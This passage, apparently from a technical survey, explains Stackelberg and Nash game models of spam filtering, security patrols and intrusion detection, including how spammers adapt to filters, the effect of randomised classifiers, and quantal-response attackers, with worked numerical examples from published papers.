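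These experiments can't show which order of moves is more realistic, because the spammers in the four collections never saw the filters under test. Their later emails reflect the filters in use at the time, along with new products to sell and other changes unrelated to filtering.

Brückner and colleagues also tested the filters against a simulated attacker, who altered the emails according to the Nash equilibrium. On the email provider's collection, this lowered the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912. The Nash filter scored 0.924 without the attack and 0.925 with it. It was therefore 3.3 points worse than logistic regression without an attack and 1.3 points better with one, so its average score is higher only if an attack is more than about 72% likely. On the mailing-list collection, it was 0.3 points worse without an attack and 1.8 points better with one, so a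 15% chance of attack is enough.

The simulated attacker mostly altered spam, although the model also lets legitimate senders change their messages. In the provider's collection, it added about 22 words to each spam email and deleted 31, but changed fewer than two words in each legitimate email.

A defender who wants to use these models has to know ρ_A, which sets how much the spammer loses by altering emails. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by tuning it on emails slightly newer than the training data, but it had almost no effect on the results for those emails. It had a much stronger effect on later emails, which a defender wouldn't have yet. They settled on a fixed value for each type of filter. Training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter, and the models' advantage shrank as the training sample grew.

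### Models in which the attacker commits first

Other researchers make the attacker the leader, as Liu and Chawla did in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (2009), which tests a search algorithm on real spam. They motivate the game by pointing out that spammers routinely modify their emails to get past filters, but this behavior would fit a game led by the defender at least as well. In a later paper, *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, they again call the game Stackelberg but solve for a Nash equilibrium, so readers can't always tell from the name which solution a paper computes.

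Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give a fuller reason for having the defender move second. Operators of a filter adjust its parameters after they notice that spam has changed. Kantarcıoğlu et al. consider it reasonable to assume that the defender can see the change, since data on spam are publicly available. The defender chooses the type of classifier and the features before the game starts, because changing these later would be expensive. So the defender first chooses the features, then the attacker changes the emails, and then the defender adjusts the weights.

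Brückner and Scheffer object to having the attacker move first, because the defender then learns how future data will differ before committing to a filter and faces an ordinary training problem. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues agree that the problem is ordinary once the attack is fixed. But they want to predict which attack a spammer will choose if he expects the filter to adapt, and use that prediction to decide which features are worth monitoring.

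One of the paper's simulations uses a single feature that averages 5 for legitimate items and 1 for malicious ones. Before any attack, the classifier misclassifies only 0.22% of items. The attacker can then multiply the feature by any factor within a range, but larger changes can reduce what he earns from each undetected item. When changes don't reduce his earnings, the error rate rises sharply even though the classifier adapts. When they reduce his earnings enough, he changes almost nothing and the error rate returns nearly to its original level. A feature that separates the classes well today may be useless later if it is easy to fake. In a study of online lending, the paper suggests checking whether applicants own their homes, to make lying about it harder.

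In the six-word game, an attacker who moves first knows that the defender will retrain the filter on whatever he sends. If he deletes words, the defender raises the weight on those that remain, so the attacker deletes almost none.

| Who moves first | Filter's weight | Words left | Defender's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (cheapest Nash equilibrium) | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.050 | 1.35 |
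| Defender | 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.038 | 1.10 |
| Spammer | 0.16 | 5.9 | 0.014 | 0.97 |

Both players do best here when the spammer leads, which couldn't happen in a zero-sum game. This result depends on the spammer keeping to his choice. Once the defender has set the weight at 0.16, the spammer would like to cut the email to about 4.4 words. If he can do that before the next update, the defender is actually the leader.

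### Spammers with several best responses

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) return to a model in which the defender moves first, but drop the assumptions that gave the attacker a single best response. The attacker chooses how often each of 1,000 common words appears in the spam he generates. If several choices are equally good for him, he picks the one that hurts the defender most. The method searches for points that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum, so it may not find the best filter.

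They trained filters on the earliest 2,000 emails from a collection of 68,338 dating from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on later years. They did the same with about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. On the emails, the new filter generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, but from 2003 onwards at least one version beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter every year. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's filter did better than the new versions from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, at least one new version matched or beat it every year, and all of them beat it from 2012 to 2014.

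"At least one version" is a generous standard, because a defender would have to choose one of the seven versions in advance. The versions differed in how much artificial spam the attacker added to the training data, and small amounts, equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam, usually worked best. The results also depended heavily on the algorithm's starting point.

If a model puts no limits on the emails a spammer can generate, the spammer may generate nonsense. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a scam email that tells readers to click a link because their account has been compromised. Rewording it to say that the account is in danger gets it past a simple filter. A string of random letters evades the filter even better but would bring in no victims. Benfield and colleagues therefore require each altered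 email to stay similar to the original. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the vectors that BERT, a Google language model, produces for the two texts. The reworded scam has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and the random letters have 0.735.

With the best settings for each year, the restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every year on both emails and reviews. It also did somewhat better than the unrestricted model and varied much less across 100 random starting points. But a typical run improved little, if at all, on logistic regression. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the median scores and those of logistic regression, taken over all the test years together, was only 0.007 to 0.021, so no single year's median could have differed by more than about 0.02.

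The tie-breaking rule may have little to do with these results. Both papers prove that the attacker can have several best responses, but the filter gives the same scores to all the ones in their proofs. The defender's loss is then the same whichever response the attacker chooses, so assuming he chooses the worst one for the defender makes no difference. The improvements more likely come from a different description of what spammers can do.

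Later work has concentrated on faster algorithms for the same kind of problem. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies such an algorithm to four spam collections, including the 2,893 messages that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) tests whether a filter trained on one collection works on another. A new collection has different senders and topics as well as different spam, so this test measures general robustness more than resistance to a spammer who has studied the filter.

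## Whether the attacker really sees the commitment

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to choose at random which roads got checkpoints and which terminals got dog patrols. ARMOR computes a Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that an attacker learns the odds by watching the patrols before he picks a target. But surveillance takes resources, undercover officers are hard to spot, and some attackers may not bother to watch. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) asked what a defender should do without knowing whether the attacker has watched.

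### The same patrols, watched or not

In their security games, as in Guo and colleagues' example with four targets, a guard may have to cover a fixed group of targets, called a schedule. An air marshal, for instance, flies out and back and so covers at least two flights. The attacker hits only one target. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game needn't be zero-sum.

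The main theorem's one condition, also used by Guo and colleagues, is that a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it. Under this condition, every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The Nash equilibria are interchangeable with or without the condition. Any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the two sides still play an equilibrium if they expect different ones, which was not guaranteed in the six-word spam game.

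The proof first turns the game into a zero-sum one. Suppose that in the customs game the inspector loses 6 instead of 3 when a shipment gets through the port, and nothing else changes. To keep the inspector indifferent, the smuggler must now use the port one time in seven instead of one in four, since 6 × 1/7 = 1 × 6/7. The inspector's odds stay at three to one because they depend only on the smuggler's payoffs. The same method works in general. Call the difference that guarding a target makes to a player's payoff that player's stake in the target. If we multiply each attack probability in a Nash equilibrium by the defender's stake, divide by the attacker's, and rescale, we get an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with the attacker's payoffs, and the defender's strategy is unchanged. The defender's Nash strategies are therefore exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, and E\*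 is that minimum.

It remains to show that the best commitment also holds him to E\*. Suppose it left him more.

1. Take a strategy that holds every target to E\* or less.
2. Find the targets that were the attacker's best options under the supposed best commitment. Lower their coverage until each pays him slightly more than E\*. The condition on schedules lets the defender do this without changing the other targets.
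3. The attacker still chooses among the same targets, but they pay him less than under the supposed best commitment, so they must have more coverage. The defender is better off, which is a contradiction.

An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows why the condition matters. In it, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded / guarded |
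|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| 2 | 4 / 3 | −3 / −2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants targets 3 and 4, so at the Nash equilibrium the guard always covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits first does better by leaving targets 1 and 2 unguarded half the time. Both targets then give the attacker 3.5, and if he breaks the tie in the defender's favour, he hits target 1 and the defender gets 9.5.

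Now suppose the defender can also have the guard cover target 2 alone. Covering target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time is then both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy. The theorem gives the defender a strategy, but the payoff can still depend greatly on whether the attacker sees the odds of coverage. Here the defender gets about 9.7 if the attacker sees them and −2 at the Nash equilibrium. There, an attacker who can't see the odds has to hit target 2, because otherwise the defender's strategy wouldn't be a best response.

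At the airport each patrol covers one place, so the condition holds automatically, and the defender usually has only one strategy that is optimal in either sense. The condition doesn't hold for air marshals' schedules. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on the return flight, but that would satisfy the condition only if the attacker believed the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

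Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the result fails without the condition. For each setting, they generated 1,000 random games with ten targets and payoffs drawn from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. When schedules covered two or three targets and the attacker hit one, the Stackelberg strategy they computed failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. That share fell to zero as they added schedules.

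They also propose a larger game in which the attacker sees the odds with some known probability. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is. Otherwise, the best choice may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy.

### When the attacker can hit several targets

The theorem no longer holds when the attacker can hit two targets at once, even if each guard covers a single target. In another example, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of three targets.

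| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 5 | −2 / 0 |
| 2 | 4 / 2 | −10 / −9 |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | −1 / 0 |

The attacker always hits target 1. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards target 1, because a guard saves 2 there and only 1 at target 2. The attacker uses his second strike on target 2, and the defender gets −10. A defender who commits first guards target 2 slightly more than half the time and target 1 otherwise. The attacker then prefers target 3 for his second strike, and the defender gets about −2.

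A guard at target 2 is useful mainly as a deterrent, and it deters only an attacker who knows about it. If the attacker isn't watching and hits targets 1 and 2 anyway, the Stackelberg strategy gives the defender −10.5. The defender therefore risks losing 0.5 to gain 8, which is worthwhile if the chance of being watched is above about 6%. In the random games, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies often differed once the attacker could hit two or three targets.

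### From patrols to classifiers

In classification, each input corresponds to a target, and its detection probability to the target's coverage. As before, the condition on schedules holds if the defender can flag any set of inputs, but it may fail for a defender limited to linear classifiers.

A spammer can send the same email thousands of times, which amounts to hitting one target repeatedly. Korzhyk and colleagues' attacker gains nothing by hitting a target twice, but if every copy of the email earns as much as the first, the campaign is a scaled-up single attack and the theorem still applies. It may fail if the filter blocks duplicates and forces the spammer to vary his messages.

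How the model treats false alarms matters more. A cap on their average rate works like a limited number of guards. Flagging an input less often never violates the cap, and the defender's payoff still depends only on the input the attacker sends, so the proof holds. The proof fails if each false alarm carries a penalty, because flagging inputs that the attacker doesn't send then also lowers the defender's payoff.

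In the three-input detection game with a false-alarm penalty of 7, the Nash defender flags only input 3, a quarter of the time, and the attacker earns 2. Leading gains the defender nothing in this game. Now suppose inputs 2 and 3 each do 1 unit more damage than they earn the attacker. The Nash strategy stays the same and gives the defender −3.26. A defender who leads gets about −2.31 by flagging input 2 a quarter of the time and input 3 half the time, or very slightly more, to make the attacker choose input 1.

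*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors on the links of a network, subject to a budget, a limit on computing capacity and a cap on the probability of any false alarm. The attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. If he can attack along only one route, every Nash defence limits him to the lowest payoff that any defence can guarantee. The proof reweights the attack probabilities as Korzhyk and colleagues did.

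The Stackelberg defence may leave the attacker with a higher payoff than the Nash defence does. Leading never lowers the defender's payoff if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and in this game it never lowers the attacker's payoff either. A sensor in a shared corridor covers every route through it, so the defender often can't lower detection on one route alone. When the attacker attacks several targets at once, the result about Nash defences still holds if the defender's stake is the same multiple of the attacker's at every target.

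In the simplest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1.

| What the attacker sees | Defence | Attack | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's position | Sensor on either route | The other route | 3 | −1 |
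| The odds | Even odds | Both routes | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing | Even odds | Both routes | 2 | 0 |

Hiding the odds gains the defender nothing here, while hiding the sensor's position gains it 1.

### Surveillance and test messages

An attacker can become a follower by watching the defender. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) restricts the Stackelberg model to attackers who carry out surveillance and can observe past defences. Plainclothes police are hard to observe, and researchers usually model malware in networks as a simultaneous-move game. Some cases fall in between, such as a filter with some published rules and some secret ones. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) defines equilibria for a defender whose choice is only partly visible, with Nash and full Stackelberg commitment as special cases.

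Surveillance can also reveal too much for randomising to work. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers attackers who see in real time whether some targets are guarded. In the customs game, suppose that on a share s of days the smuggler sees where the inspector is, and on the rest knows only the odds. With odds of three to one, the inspector loses 0.75 + 0.75s on average. An inspector who stays at the port every day loses 1, so randomising does better only if the smuggler sees the inspector on fewer than a third of days.

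A spammer can do his surveillance by opening an email account and sending himself test messages. What he learns depends on how the filter randomises:

- If the filter makes a fresh draw for every message, he learns detection probabilities. Sending 400 copies of a message usually gives him its probability to within 5 percentage points.
- If the company draws one classifier and uses it for all messages, he learns about the realised classifier and can look for something it passes.
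- If the filter fixes a separate draw for each possible message, for instance by computing it from the text and a secret key, another copy of the same message tells him nothing new.

Fresh draws are weak against an attacker who can fail without penalty. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out that a classifier which is right with probability p on each draw is right N times in a row with probability p to the power N. If it catches a message 90% of the time, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. With a fixed draw, his chance stays at 10% however many copies he sends.

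That comparison assumes the attacker keeps sending the same input. If he can make ten versions that work equally well, and each has its own fixed draw, his chance is back to 65%. A single fixed classifier might catch all ten, but he can also use its answers to work out what to change. The attacker in Dritsoula and colleagues' model has less reason to keep trying, because he is penalized every time he is detected. His expected payoff is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first.

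Fixing the draw for each input also hurts some ordinary users. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against people who copy a classifier by training their own model on its answers. The defence alters the answers in a way that depends only on the input, so a copier can't average the changes away by repeating a query. But it also gets the same inputs wrong every time, so a legitimate sender whose email is misclassified can't get a different result by sending it again.

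Randomising only partly hides a classifier from someone who queries it. In work that *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reviews, adding random noise to a classifier's weights lowered the success rate of evasion from 80% to 65% on some datasets. The noisy versions were still accurate, so the attacker could train a good copy on their answers. The review suggests looking for unusual query patterns instead. Randomness is more useful when the number of queries is limited. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a general method for randomising a classifier to protect it against attackers with a limited number of queries. For two well-separated classes, the method at most doubles the classifier's ordinary error.

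### The slower side leads

A filter that changes every few hours isn't much of a commitment, even if spammers can see it perfectly. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts. In their model, the faster side makes many changes between one change by the slower side and the next. This gives the faster side time to settle on a best response. The slower side should choose with that response in mind, which makes it the Stackelberg leader.

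If a company keeps a filter in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, and the company leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. They care how many emails get past the retrained filter, not the one they saw when they wrote them. Ride-sharing drivers have exploited a fast pricing algorithm in this way by logging off together so that it would detect a shortage, then coming back when fares had risen.

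Zrnic and colleagues prove that simple learning methods lead to the equilibrium with the slower side as leader, if the difference in speed is large enough and some regularity conditions hold. The faster side can improve its choice by ordinary gradient descent. A defender that leads has a harder task because it doesn't know how the attackers will respond. It deploys a slightly altered classifier, waits for them to adapt, measures the loss and adjusts. The bound on its average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates, which is a long time if the filter changes once a month.

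A defender with enough computing power can choose its speed, and may prefer to follow. Zrnic and colleagues begin by showing this for a linear prediction. Suppose a platform predicts an outcome from one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and equals the outcome until people alter it. Everyone wants a high prediction and can raise the feature by up to 2. If they all raise it by m, the platform's best weight is 1/(1 + m²), and their predictions rise by m/(1 + m²).

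| Who leads | Amount added to the feature | Platform's weight | Rise in predictions | Platform's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Users | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the platform leads, users face a fixed weight and add as much as they can to the feature. If users lead instead, they add less, because a larger change would make the platform reduce that weight. Both sides then do better than when the platform leads, as they did when the spammer led in the six-word game. This example is rather special, because a platform that could also add a constant to its predictions would use it to cancel a change that everybody makes.

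Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only people with a negative label change their features, a change that a constant couldn't fully correct. Neither side does worse when those people lead, and sometimes both do better. In simulations on artificial data with a limit of 2 on the change, both sides gained from this order when 10% or 50% of people had a positive label. The order made no difference at 90% or when the limit was 1.

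The model represents the whole population of attackers by one collective choice, which may not suit spam. One spammer among thousands hardly affects the next version of the filter, so he has little reason to hold back to avoid provoking a change. A defender who adapts quickly may then face many small followers instead of a leader. If both sides adapt at about the same speed, neither keeps its strategy fixed long enough to lead, and they may cycle like the players in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game.

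### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Even an attacker who knows the odds may not find his best response. In Lin and colleagues' network, an attacker who sees the sensors can find it with a standard shortest-path calculation, but if he sees only the odds of each sensor layout, the problem is NP-hard. Lin and colleagues tried listing the best routes against each layout the defender might draw. In 3,000 comparisons, the list contained a best response to the odds only 53.8% of the time.

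Quantal response is a common model of such mistakes. The attacker chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff to him. At λ = 0 he chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to a best response. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against this attacker.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove that as the attacker's rationality λ grows, the leader's best payoff approaches the strong Stackelberg payoff, provided that small changes in the commitment can break ties in the leader's favour. The Stackelberg commitment itself may earn the leader much less, because a quantal attacker chooses among exactly tied options with equal probability at every λ.

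In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the Stackelberg leader plays U half the time, which leaves the follower tied between L and R, and expects 2.5. A quantal follower plays L and R with equal probability, so the leader gets 1.5.

| Follower's λ | Leader's best probability of U | Leader's payoff with that probability | Leader's payoff with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.27 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 2.47 | 1.5 |
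| 1,000 | 0.496 | 2.50 | 1.5 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the best commitment at large λ need not resemble the Stackelberg one. When the payoffs converge, however, their proof implies that the best commitments must approach the set of Stackelberg commitments. If the game has several, the best commitments can stay far from a particular one, but if it has only one, they converge to it, as in the table. The harmful mistake may be very small, such as playing 0.5 instead of 0.496.

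Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on a defender who places decoys in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software flaws. Identical machines made ties common. Across 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ, the quantal commitment always beat the Stackelberg one. In one of the 16-machine games, the average gain was only 0.19 on a loss of about 77, or about 0.25%. In another, the Stackelberg calculation predicted a loss of 63, but the actual loss was about 80. They also report gains of 46% to 175% from varying the game's parameters, which are hard to reconcile with the 0.25% gain.

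The quantal commitment also did better against some attackers who made other kinds of mistakes, including one who broke near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against several who usually or always chose one particular best response. The experiments didn't include attackers who learn over time.

Errors in the defender's own estimates can have a similar effect. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a class of games in which many commitments lie close to a point where the follower's best response changes. With ten actions for each player, at least 48% of randomly chosen commitments can be within 0.05 of such a point. The theorem covers only randomly chosen commitments, but the best mixed commitment usually lies exactly at a tie between the follower's best responses.

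In a detection game, the defender deliberately creates ties between the attacker's options. With the original three inputs this is harmless, because every tied input gives the defender the same payoff. The ties become harmful if input 3 does 10 units of damage instead of 3. With a false-alarm penalty of 4, flagging the inputs with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.5 gives the defender an expected payoff of −1.75 if the attacker avoids input 3, but −4.08 against a quantal attacker, who sends it a third of the time. Flagging input 3 every time adds 0.3 in false-alarm losses, but an attacker with λ = 2 then sends it less than 1% of the time, and the defender's payoff is about −2.1.
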